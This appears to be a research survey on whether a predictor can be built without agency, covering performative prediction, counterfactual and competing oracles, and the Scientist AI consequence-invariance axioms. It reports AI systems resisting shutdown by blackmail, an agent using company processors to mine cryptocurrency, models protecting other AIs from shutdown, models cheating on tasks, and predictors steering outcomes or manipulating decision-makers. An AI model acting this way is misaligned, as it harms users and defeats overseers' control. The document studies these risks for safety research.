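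Training a model only to predict could still produce a search. A base model trained on grandmasters' games can't memorise a reply to every position, so it might learn to predict strong moves by searching for them. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks trained without an explicit world-model learn one anyway, and may even learn to plan. AlphaGo's policy network might therefore look ahead internally, although DeepMind gave it no search. A model that has to predict people with many different goals might also benefit from the search component Wentworth describes, which can take any of those goals as input.

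A search of this kind is not necessarily dangerous. If the base model uses the search's plans only to predict what a grandmaster will do, it is still not selecting its own outputs for their effects. But the same machinery might come to choose the model's answers by what those answers would cause, and training might not correct this. If answers during training affect nothing, a network that answers accurately in order to gain people's trust has the same training error as one that simply answers accurately. Some researchers make the stronger claim that very accurate predictors will tend to become *consequentialist*, meaning that they select answers by their results. Bengio and colleagues offer a bound meant to cover inner optimisers.

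Proving or disproving Wentworth's conclusion would solve the agent structure problem, but it would not show whether a forecaster whose answers affect nothing contains a search. His premise is about systems that steer distant parts of the world, and such a forecaster steers nothing.

### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post, argues that large language models may behave capably without agent structure. Its author writes that in 2019 he would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control. The actual systems did not seem to behave this way. When they cheated on tasks or tried to avoid being replaced, they seemed to be opportunistically trying one more strategy rather than following a larger plan.

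The post's explanation is that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits, each of which performs only a few steps in sequence. The circuits overlap in the same parameters, an arrangement called *superposition*, so the model can hold far more of them than if each had its own. A shallow selection process picks the circuits that suit the current text. Unlike entries in an ordinary lookup table, the circuits can work on new inputs, and one circuit can use another's output.

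A single circuit would then be too simple to scheme. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. He admits that this is extremely speculative, and that long written reasoning complicates the argument because it lets a model perform many more steps in sequence. But he regards each word fragment as a bottleneck that passes on only about ten bits.

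One reply disputed the bottleneck because a language model processing a new word fragment can also consult internal states it computed for earlier ones, which gives it access to far more than ten bits. This access is still limited, because a state can influence only later layers and a model has roughly a hundred layers. David Mannheim objected that people also have small short-term memories and rely mostly on shallow heuristics, yet still pursue goals. The author replied that people can probably keep much more in mind than a language model passes on in one word.

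A more serious objection is that safe circuits may not add up to a safe model. One commenter noted that simple circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into any program. Checking each circuit separately would therefore show little about what they do together, and the commenter expected any resulting safety to hold only in situations like those in training. Another commenter couldn't see what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned.

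The post's description of language models could still be right despite these objections, and several commenters broadly accepted it. But a system made of shallow circuits could still have agent structure if the circuits together represent outcomes and use them to select outputs. The behaviour of models in early 2026 is also limited evidence, because stronger optimisation might appear only in more capable models, a reply the post acknowledges.

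## Predictors whose answers change what they predict

The weather forecaster is an easy case because forecasts hardly affect the weather. Other forecasts change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a lender that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if releasing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that this change can make a prediction false or self-fulfilling.

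When a forecast can change what it predicts, several different forecasts may each be correct if released, or none may be. Something besides the facts therefore has to determine the output, so "a system that only predicts" does not specify a computation, let alone a non-agentic one.

### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* gives a forecast p a score S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. If the outcomes have probabilities q, the expected score is

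S(p, q) = Σ_i q_i S(p, i).

The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the probabilities the forecaster believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The logarithmic score, ln p_i, is strictly proper. Its negative is the *log loss*, which base models are trained to minimise. Someone who believes there is an 80 per cent chance of rain expects a log loss of 0.50 nats from reporting 80 per cent and 0.54 nats from reporting 90 per cent.

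This guarantee assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and writes f(p) for the probabilities that hold once p is public. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point*, if f(p) = p. The expected score is now S(p, f(p)), so a forecaster can raise it by reporting more accurate probabilities or by choosing a report that makes the outcome easier to predict.

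### A bank with two correct forecasts

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published forecast of failure is below one half, and with probability 0.8 otherwise, because a high forecast frightens depositors. Both 0.05 and 0.8 are self-consistent. Their expected log losses are

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.20 nats, and
−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats.

A predictor that picks the forecast with the best expected score will publish 0.05, which keeps the bank open. It is steering the outcome, although in a direction most people would like.

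If the higher probability is 0.95 instead of 0.8, both self-consistent forecasts have an expected loss of 0.20, and whether the bank fails may depend on which one the program happens to consider first. If it is 0.99, the expected loss of the higher forecast is only 0.06, so the best-scoring forecast is the one that almost certainly ruins the bank. Under any proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecast, which tends to favour outcomes that are close to certain. In a similar example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and no strictly proper rule would make 60 the best of the three.

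Checking the forecasts against events does not reveal the steering. If a predictor publishes a failure probability of 0.8 for each of a hundred such banks, about eighty fail, and its forecasts look well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that data produced under a self-consistent predictor cannot refute the claim that the predictor is optimal.

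### When the best-scoring forecast is false

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can match the risk that results from it, because a forecast over 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent by triggering extra care, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. That forecast is inaccurate and leaves these patients with a 90 per cent risk of death.

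A forecaster may prefer a false report even when an accurate one exists. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The only accurate forecast is then 72.2 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent makes the true chance 72.5 per cent, but it has a slightly lower expected squared error than the accurate forecast because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

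Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomly drawn functions f, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each and found that, under a quadratic score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. With only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for a misreport then varies enormously between probabilities, so a model trained this way might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

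The source of the problem shows up in the derivative of the expected score for a two-outcome forecast, where p is the forecast and q = f(p) is the true probability:

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂q) f′(p).

The first term rewards a better match with the world as it is, and the second rewards changing the world. Training on a fixed set of past outcomes uses only the first term. For the coin, following both terms leads to 75 per cent. Following only the first leads to 72.2 per cent if the data are updated after each step.

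Perdomo and colleagues study a procedure of this second kind, in which developers fit a model, release it, collect new data and refit it. They call a model *performatively stable* if refitting would not change it, and prove that the procedure converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data depend weakly enough on the model. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.05, and one of 0.6 leads to 0.8. In the hospital example, the forecast alternates between 90 and 20 per cent indefinitely.

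Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such procedures could be safer, because the starting point determines the forecast and the system does not optimise its choice for any goal. They seem right about the lack of a goal, but the bank whose first forecast was 0.6 is still likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues treat released predictions as interventions and have the Scaffold choose among self-consistent predictions by explicit rules.

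### What historical data leave open

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes ask what an oracle learns from historical data that its own answers did not affect. Many policies fit such data equally well and behave differently only after release. They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores a prediction's effects when choosing it, and *consequence-aware* if it considers them. A consequence-aware oracle can behave as a consequentialist.

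A consequence-blind oracle could have an accurate model of the world, including the computer it runs on, without connecting that computer's output to the answer it is choosing. But such an oracle might predict a copy of itself, which predicts another copy, and so on until the answers settle on some fixed point. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it could avoid this by assuming the published answer will come from a simpler oracle. They do not specify which one, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. In the original bank example, assuming a simple oracle that always answers 10 per cent leads to a forecast of 5 per cent, while assuming one that always answers 50 per cent leads to a forecast of 80 per cent.

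The historical data also don't determine whether an oracle reports its honest estimates or maximises its expected score. Suppose outcome A would have an 80 per cent probability if the oracle reported 80, and a 30 per cent probability if it reported 30. An oracle that maximises its score would report 80, while one that reports honestly could give either number. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that doesn't improve the score on past data.

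The data also leave open whether the oracle is *myopic*, that is, whether it considers each prediction in isolation. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would have an incentive to bring about many easy ones, while one that minimised its total error would have an incentive to make people stop asking. Myopia removes these incentives but still allows an oracle to pick the more predictable of two futures for the bank. Myopia may also fail if the oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, since the copies could then help one another across questions. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a fully consequence-blind oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they say they do not know how to train for one.

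Performative prediction also complicates the test based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, which changes how readers react to a weather forecaster and checks that its forecasts stay the same. If depositors become more nervous and the bank's higher probability of failure rises from 0.8 to 0.95, a forecaster that had published 0.8 must change its forecast to stay accurate. A changed forecast is therefore not enough to show that a predictor is steering, and the test has to distinguish tracking readers' reactions from exploiting them.

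### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the incentive to steer by scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event E, called an erasure, occurs with some small probability. If E occurs, the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome, and the oracle receives a score. If E doesn't occur, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. For a quantity F and an answer o, the reward is

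R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers gains the oracle nothing, because every world in which it has readers pays zero.

The three cases above show how this differs from other ideas of a correct forecast. Suppose that, without a published forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.05, the hospital gives no extra care, and the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time.

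| Case | Best expected score | Self-consistent | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5% | 5% or 80% | 5% |
| Hospital | 70% | None | 90% |
| Coin | 75% | 72.2% | 70% |

The counterfactual forecast for the hospital is false once doctors read it, but it is the most useful of these forecasts because it leads them to give the patients extra care.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if no prediction were published, publishing the correct counterfactual answer of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden but not when they were public. Users of such a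 predictor have to work out how publication will change the result.

The design also restricts what people can ask. A question about whether a treatment works gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to break this rule because they will still want the answer.

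Using several oracles can bring back self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody breaks the safeguard. Suppose two companies each publish a counterfactual forecast for the bank, and depositors react to either. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people read the other's. If either publishes 0.8, the other's correct answer is also 0.8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, a *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This makes elaborate manipulation difficult but would not help the bank, because a one-word answer can start a run. They recommend asking it only questions whose best answer stays the same whichever answer is published.

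Neither design specifies a non-agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that the oracle is an extremely intelligent reward-maximiser that would like to escape, then arrange its rewards or options so that it can't gain by manipulating people. This assumption is a strength if the system turns out to be an agent, but it leaves open how to build a system that isn't one.

### Making predictors compete

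If forecasts affect outcomes because someone acts on them, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with and without extra care. A single predictor can still manipulate the choice. Honest answers lead to extra care and an expected log loss of 0.50. If the predictor instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds it, and the honest forecast of 90 per cent without extra care has an expected loss of only 0.33. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop a single predictor from manipulating the choice in this way.

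Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. For the action actually taken, predictor i receives

S_i = s(p_i, q) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} s(p_j, q),

where s is an ordinary strictly proper rule, q gives the true probabilities and n is the number of predictors. A more predictable outcome raises everyone's ordinary score, and these gains cancel. The decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker then takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge, and every predictor is honest about that action.

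Suppose one predictor in the hospital example falsely claims that the risk with extra care is 95 per cent. A rival can truthfully report 20 per cent, and the hospital then gives the care. The rival's expected log loss is 0.50 and the first predictor's is 2.41, so the first predictor loses 1.91 nats and the rival gains the same amount.

Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training signal include the effect of predictions on the decision. Without the competitive score, models became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate overall, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving early. With the competitive score, both accuracy and utility kept rising. In a second experiment, with models that had already learned to manipulate, competition between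 two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. No real predictors do, but the experiment with slightly different predictions suggests that small disagreements are tolerable. The method also needs a decision-maker whose options cover the ways a forecast can affect the outcome. A hospital can list its treatments, but whether the bank survives depends on thousands of depositors whom nobody controls. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only this competitive type gives the required incentive, and infers that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

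### From good prediction to consequentialism

All of these remedies concern predictors that would exploit an opportunity to steer. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently good predictor would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct a 2008 version of the argument by Yudkowsky, which concerns systems that imitate people:

1. Learning to imitate people means predicting what they would do.
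2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and direct all available resources to the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and do it.

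For a general predictor, the argument can start at the second premise. The second and third premises are plausible for hard problems. They are also fairly harmless, because a program can choose which calculation to run next without considering anything outside the computer. Cohen and Hutter accept both for the sake of argument and dispute the last two. They object to the fourth because seizing control makes most sense for long-term goals, and making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal.

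Their main objection is to the fifth premise. The part that directs attention needs a model of what its choices do. In one model, the choices affect only the computation until the prediction is finished, while in another they also affect the rest of the world through the computer. Both models fit everything that happened in training, because the choices never visibly affected anything outside the computation before it finished. Cohen and Hutter argue that the system will adopt the first model because it is simpler, and will therefore never consider taking control.

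Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model requires something extra even from a predictor that already understands the world, including its own computer. To compare options, the system has to represent what would happen if the computer did something other than what it actually does, and no description of the actual world supplies the rule that connects each option to its effects.

A second reply to the argument is that fitting past data gives no reward for influencing the future. If part of a network sacrificed some accuracy during training to try to influence events, the error would rise and the next update would weaken that part. A schemer would therefore have to recognise training reliably from the start, or training would remove it before it learned to.

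This reply is strong against predictors that lose accuracy by steering. It is weaker when steering doesn't reduce accuracy, because training that doesn't reward influence doesn't necessarily penalize it. For example, the training error can't show whether a predictor prefers the more frightening of two self-consistent forecasts if the training data contain no such choice.

The reply also requires the data to be fixed at every stage of development. Suppose a company releases a hundred predictors, half of which happen to settle on 0.05 for banks like the one above and half on 0.99, and keeps those with the lowest error. It will keep the ones that settle on 0.99 and ruin banks, although none of them was optimising for that. Hudson lists this kind of selection, along with inner optimisers, among the ways steering could arise without anyone training for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional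 Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a related effect in a simulated content recommender. When the researchers added *meta-learning*, in which an outer training process adjusts how a system learns, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing which users they had to predict. Meta-learners sometimes failed simple tests for this behaviour, but passed once the researchers applied a countermeasure.

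If developers keep the data fixed, the dispute is about the fifth premise, that a system that learned to pursue accuracy inside a computation will also pursue it through effects it never observed in training. Those who accept the premise think that a generally intelligent system would use a new way to improve its accuracy when one was available. Those who reject it think that this would require a more complicated model that training gives the system no reason to learn. Neither side has proved its claim, and the answer may differ between predictors. A network trained only on weather records would have to learn, without examples, that its outputs influence people. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of AI systems whose answers influence people, so it may learn the more complicated model much more easily.

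## Consequence-invariance: axioms for a predictor without preferences

Whether a good predictor learns to steer events depends partly on what its training rewards. Bengio and colleagues want a training process that would run the same way if equally probable futures were swapped, because such a process could not reward a predictor for bringing about one of them over another. They call this property *consequence-invariance*. Their definitions are the most developed attempt to specify mathematically a capable predictor that has no preferences about the world.

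### Three pillars of agency

The design comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation whose scientific director is Bengio. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), divides agency into three "pillars". *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it efficiently.

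Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has all three. A chess engine, for example, has a goal but hardly any affordances. LawZero plans to restrict the Scientist AI's affordances and keep goals out of it, while making it as intelligent as possible.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They count a classifier as goal-directed if its designers give double weight to one class, but not if it is trained with the ordinary log loss. Suppose a forecaster has no evidence for rain or for sun. To minimise the ordinary log loss, it should report 50 per cent for each. If errors on rainy days count double, it should report a 67 per cent chance of rain, even though it still has no evidence for rain.

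This notion of preference is broad enough to include exaggerating the chance of rain, which is different from trying to make it rain. But it lets a symmetry condition replace the list of forbidden goals that Kosoy's score and MEG both need. The condition permits the goal of accuracy but excludes goals such as selling umbrellas, which favour one of two equally probable outcomes for its own sake.

### Goals that nobody specified

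LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes two ways for a system to have goals. In *explicit agency*, designers openly build in the goal, for example with a loop that keeps prompting a model until it finishes a task. *Implicit agency* is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. The essay attributes it, as Bengio and colleagues do, to imitation of human text and to the reinforcement learning that follows.

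The evidence that such behaviour occurs is stronger than the evidence about its causes. In December 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In an experiment by Anthropic, models from several developers had access to a fictional company's email and resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. LawZero accepts that parts of the experiment were contrived and that such studies often don't identify a cause.

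In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio gave a reason to suspect imitation in particular. Models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a means to some other goal, but protecting others like oneself is very human. This suggests imitation, though the behaviour could have other causes.

### Statements, sources and released answers

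The Scientist AI design changes the training data to prevent imitation. *Contextualisation* rewrites each piece of text as either a factual observation or a communication act. A *factual observation* records a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act*, which is what most text becomes, records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false statement "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true.

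The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. Suppose a company is equally likely to announce that its new drug works whether or not it does. The announcement should not change the Predictor's belief about the drug, even if many newspapers repeat it. An announcement from a laboratory that often publishes failures should count for more. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, which trains it to answer factual questions even on subjects where it has seen only opinions. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments will have to show how well this works.

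The Predictor takes a question (x, y) and returns a number Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of statement y given statement x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

where D is the fixed set of n training records and P₀ is the prior, which might favour causal models with short descriptions. The Predictor is stateless, and it starts from random weights instead of an existing language model. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how probable they are. Fornasiere and colleagues think this proposing component can be less trustworthy, because the Predictor checks what it produces.

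*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 version of the design, objects that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. Contextualisation doesn't remove that ability. Bengio and colleagues expect that someone could recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good Predictor, so it must be able to predict what a blackmailer would write. They claim that it will not answer a factual question as the blackmailer would.

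Another objection in the same critique is that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world. Commenters replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor can also learn from experiments that people have already run. When two theories fit the data equally well, it can't run a new experiment to decide between them, and Fornasiere and colleagues intend it to average over both. Being unable to experiment may make the Predictor worse at science, but it doesn't give the Predictor a goal.

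Because released answers can affect what happens next, the design treats each release as an intervention, written do(Q̃(y | x) = q), where Q̃ is the released answer. In the bank example, a Predictor that treated its own 80 per cent forecast as evidence might infer that the bank has hidden debts, since it would not normally give such a forecast without a reason. Treating the forecast as an intervention blocks this inference, so the forecast can change the Predictor's beliefs about what depositors will do but not about the bank's past. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating questions about such interventions accurately is an open problem.

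### Removing the training signal

The paper's central requirement, number 3.36, restricts how developers train the Predictor. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired.

The requirement excludes reinforcement learning from users' reactions. It also excludes releasing a hundred predictors and keeping those with the lowest error, because that would favour predictors whose forecasts cause bank runs. It allows questions about consequences, so training may penalise a Predictor for misjudging the probability of a bank run, but not for causing one.

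Developers may add what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, as long as they treat it as ordinary evidence. But if a company retrains its Predictor every month and keeps whichever design pleased customers most, the company itself supplies the forbidden feedback about consequences, though more slowly. The paper's introduction prohibits letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, but a commercial developer might find that rule hard to follow.

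Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to meet the requirement, which is to divide the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The first part trains the Predictor's beliefs about the data and their causes, and the second extends those beliefs to the future. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that errors in the second part can't alter the beliefs in the first, so training never changes the Predictor's beliefs about the past because of what they imply for the future.

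### Shuffling equally probable futures

A ban on explicit signals might not exclude every implicit one, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical condition. A *world* is a complete description of what is true at every time. The *past* includes the training data and everything that could have caused them. The rest is the *future*, which includes the Predictor's released answers. A *consequence shuffle*, written σ, is a rule that rearranges worlds and meets three conditions:

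- it is reversible;
- it leaves everything in the past unchanged;
- it preserves the prior, so that any event E and its shuffled version σE are equally probable: P₀(σE) = P₀(E).

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. Swapping heads and tails is a shuffle, provided it also swaps everything that depends on the toss, such as who wins a bet. If the coin instead lands heads 75 per cent of the time, this swap is not a shuffle, because heads and tails are not equally probable.

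Some shuffles always exist, because the model derives all chance events from fair random bits. For example, two such bits can represent the biased coin, with heads meaning that they are not both 1. Swapping 0 and 1 in both bits is a shuffle, but it turns "heads" into "the bits are not both 0", which also has a probability of 75 per cent but has no everyday meaning.

Bengio and colleagues then define invariance for three things. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

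Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

whenever both are questions that the Predictor can take. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its shuffled version. An objective is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), which means that the two predictors always get the same score. A training process is invariant if

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν is the probability that an update turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t. Shuffling the predictor before an update therefore has the same effect as shuffling it afterwards.

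The design requires only the objective and the training process to be invariant. Requiring every intermediate predictor to be invariant would be too strict, because a network with random weights almost certainly gives asymmetric answers by accident, and a partly trained one makes asymmetric errors.

### Why the posterior is invariant

The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, and the proof takes three steps. By the definition of conditional probability,

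P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The data D belong to the past, which σ leaves unchanged, so D is the same event as σD. The right-hand side is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and D", divided by that of the shuffled version of "x and D". Since σ preserves the prior, removing it from both changes nothing:

P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P_n(y | x).

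The posterior can still assign a high probability to a future event. If past measurements make rain much more probable than sun, no shuffle exchanges the two, so the posterior may give rain as high a probability as the evidence supports.

### A walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's main example shows what the condition excludes. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor releases a forecast q of the probability that the marker will move right. The true probability is q if q lies between ¼ and ¾, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. Every forecast in this range is correct once released, so the predictor could influence the marker's direction without losing accuracy.

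Formally, the marker goes right if a random number η between 0 and 1 is at most q, after applying the limits. This inequality is reversed in the paper, apparently by mistake, since ½ would then be the only self-consistent forecast.

Now consider the shuffle that replaces η with 1 − η at every step and each released forecast q with 1 − q. It exchanges right and left, so position z becomes −z. The example assumes that all released forecasts are equally probable in advance, so the shuffle preserves the prior. Invariance then requires

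Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The predictor's push to the right at position z is b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½. The condition then requires the pushes at z and −z to be equal and opposite, b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) = 0.

| Aim of the forecasts | Push at −3 | Push at 0 | Push at 3 | Allowed by the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 5 from everywhere | +¼ | +¼ | +¼ | No |
| Stay near 0 | +¼ | 0 | −¼ | Yes |
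| Reach 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | −¼ | 0 | +¼ | Yes |

An invariant predictor therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from both sides of zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror does not rule out steering to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The mirror also allows a preference for predictable futures. For example, a predictor that pushes the marker outwards on both sides has an expected log loss of 0.56 at each step away from zero, compared with 0.69 if it always forecasts ½.

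A stricter shuffle, which the paper doesn't discuss, seems to exclude all of these aims. Suppose σ reverses only the tenth step, by changing the random number and the released forecasts for that step alone. The marker's position before the step stays the same, but right and left swap. If forecasts for different steps are independent under the prior, this shuffle preserves the prior, so invariance requires Q(right | z) = Q(left | z) = ½ at every position.

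The posterior also gives this result to someone who doesn't yet know which forecast the system will release. An honest Predictor queried about what would happen after a release of 0.7 would return 0.7. Whoever chooses which forecast to release can therefore still steer the marker. In this design, that choice is made in the Scaffold, the explicit code around the Predictor.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) wants to remove even this choice, because a capable system could learn to exploit any rule that picks one self-consistent forecast out of several. Heitzig's oracle instead releases a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly those that could result if readers adopted some part of the set or ignored it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists.

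For the bank that fails with probability 0.05 unless a high forecast raises this to 0.8, the set contains only 0.05. If depositors were already nervous enough that the bank would fail with probability 0.8 without any forecast, the set would contain only 0.8. The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the answer depends on what people expected beforehand. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, so somebody still has to choose between the two rules in advance.

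### What the axioms allow

A predictor can satisfy the invariance axioms without being honest. One that answers 50 per cent to every question satisfies them. So does one that always reports 1 − P_n(y | x), because the posterior is invariant and subtracting it from 1 doesn't change that, but this predictor misleads its users about almost everything. To ensure honesty, the design separately requires that the Bayesian posterior be the only predictor that minimizes training loss.

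The protection also depends on the prior, since a shuffle can exchange only equally probable events. Suppose low and high forecasts for the bank are equally probable in advance. If the bank fails with probability 0.05 after a low forecast and 0.95 after a high one, its overall probability of failure is 0.5. A shuffle can then exchange failure with survival, so an invariant predictor must give them equal probabilities unless it knows which forecast the system will release. If the probability of failure after a high forecast is 0.8 instead, the overall probability is 0.425. No shuffle can then exchange failure with survival, so the axioms don't require the predictor to give them equal probabilities.

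Under a different prior, even a Predictor that steers could count as invariant. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the released forecasts pushing the marker to 5, the posterior predicts that outcome and is invariant by the proof above. Bengio and colleagues note that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies will depend on the prior in this way. They therefore need a prior that is neutral about what the Predictor will release.

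Consequence-invariance does not protect events that the past already settles, such as next year's eclipses, because no shuffle changes them. This seems harmless, since a predictor cannot influence them. The past does not settle events that a released answer could change.

The more counterparts an event has, the stronger the protection. Suppose shuffles can turn an event into any of nine others, only one of the ten can happen, and we can ask the Predictor about all of them. An invariant predictor must give all ten the same probability, so if its answers are consistent, none can exceed 10 per cent. In the paper's second example, the marker moves around a circle and somebody adds a random offset to its position after release. Bengio and colleagues argue that an invariant predictor can't distinguish the offsets, and so can't drive the marker to any particular position.

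They call the number of such symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it. This may be the axioms' biggest weakness, because the outcomes that matter most seldom have obvious counterparts. For example, they want to prevent an AI system from escaping human oversight, but it is difficult to think of an equally probable event that mirrors such an escape. Shuffles of random bits supply counterparts, but nobody could describe most of them in a question.

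### The informal and formal requirements

Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective which rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred futures cannot be invariant. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but one makes event A more likely and the other makes event B more likely, where A and B have the same prior probability. An objective that rewards A gives the first predictor a better score. If we exchange A and B, the first predictor makes B more likely and the second makes A more likely. The objective must then reverse its ranking, but an invariant objective would keep the ranking the same.

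This is an informal argument about one standard kind of violation. Bengio and colleagues leave exactly how the two requirements relate to future work. The informal requirement doesn't seem to imply the formal one. For example, an objective that counts errors on rainy days twice contains no signal about consequences, but it isn't invariant if rain and sun are equally probable.

An ordinary neural network would probably fail the formal requirement for another reason. Networks tend to learn common phrases faster than rare ones, and the shuffled version of a short statement may be long and strange. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to test from outside, but they believe an objective can be designed to meet it. For example, developers could choose training questions so that each question and its shuffled versions are equally likely to appear.

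### Criticism of the design

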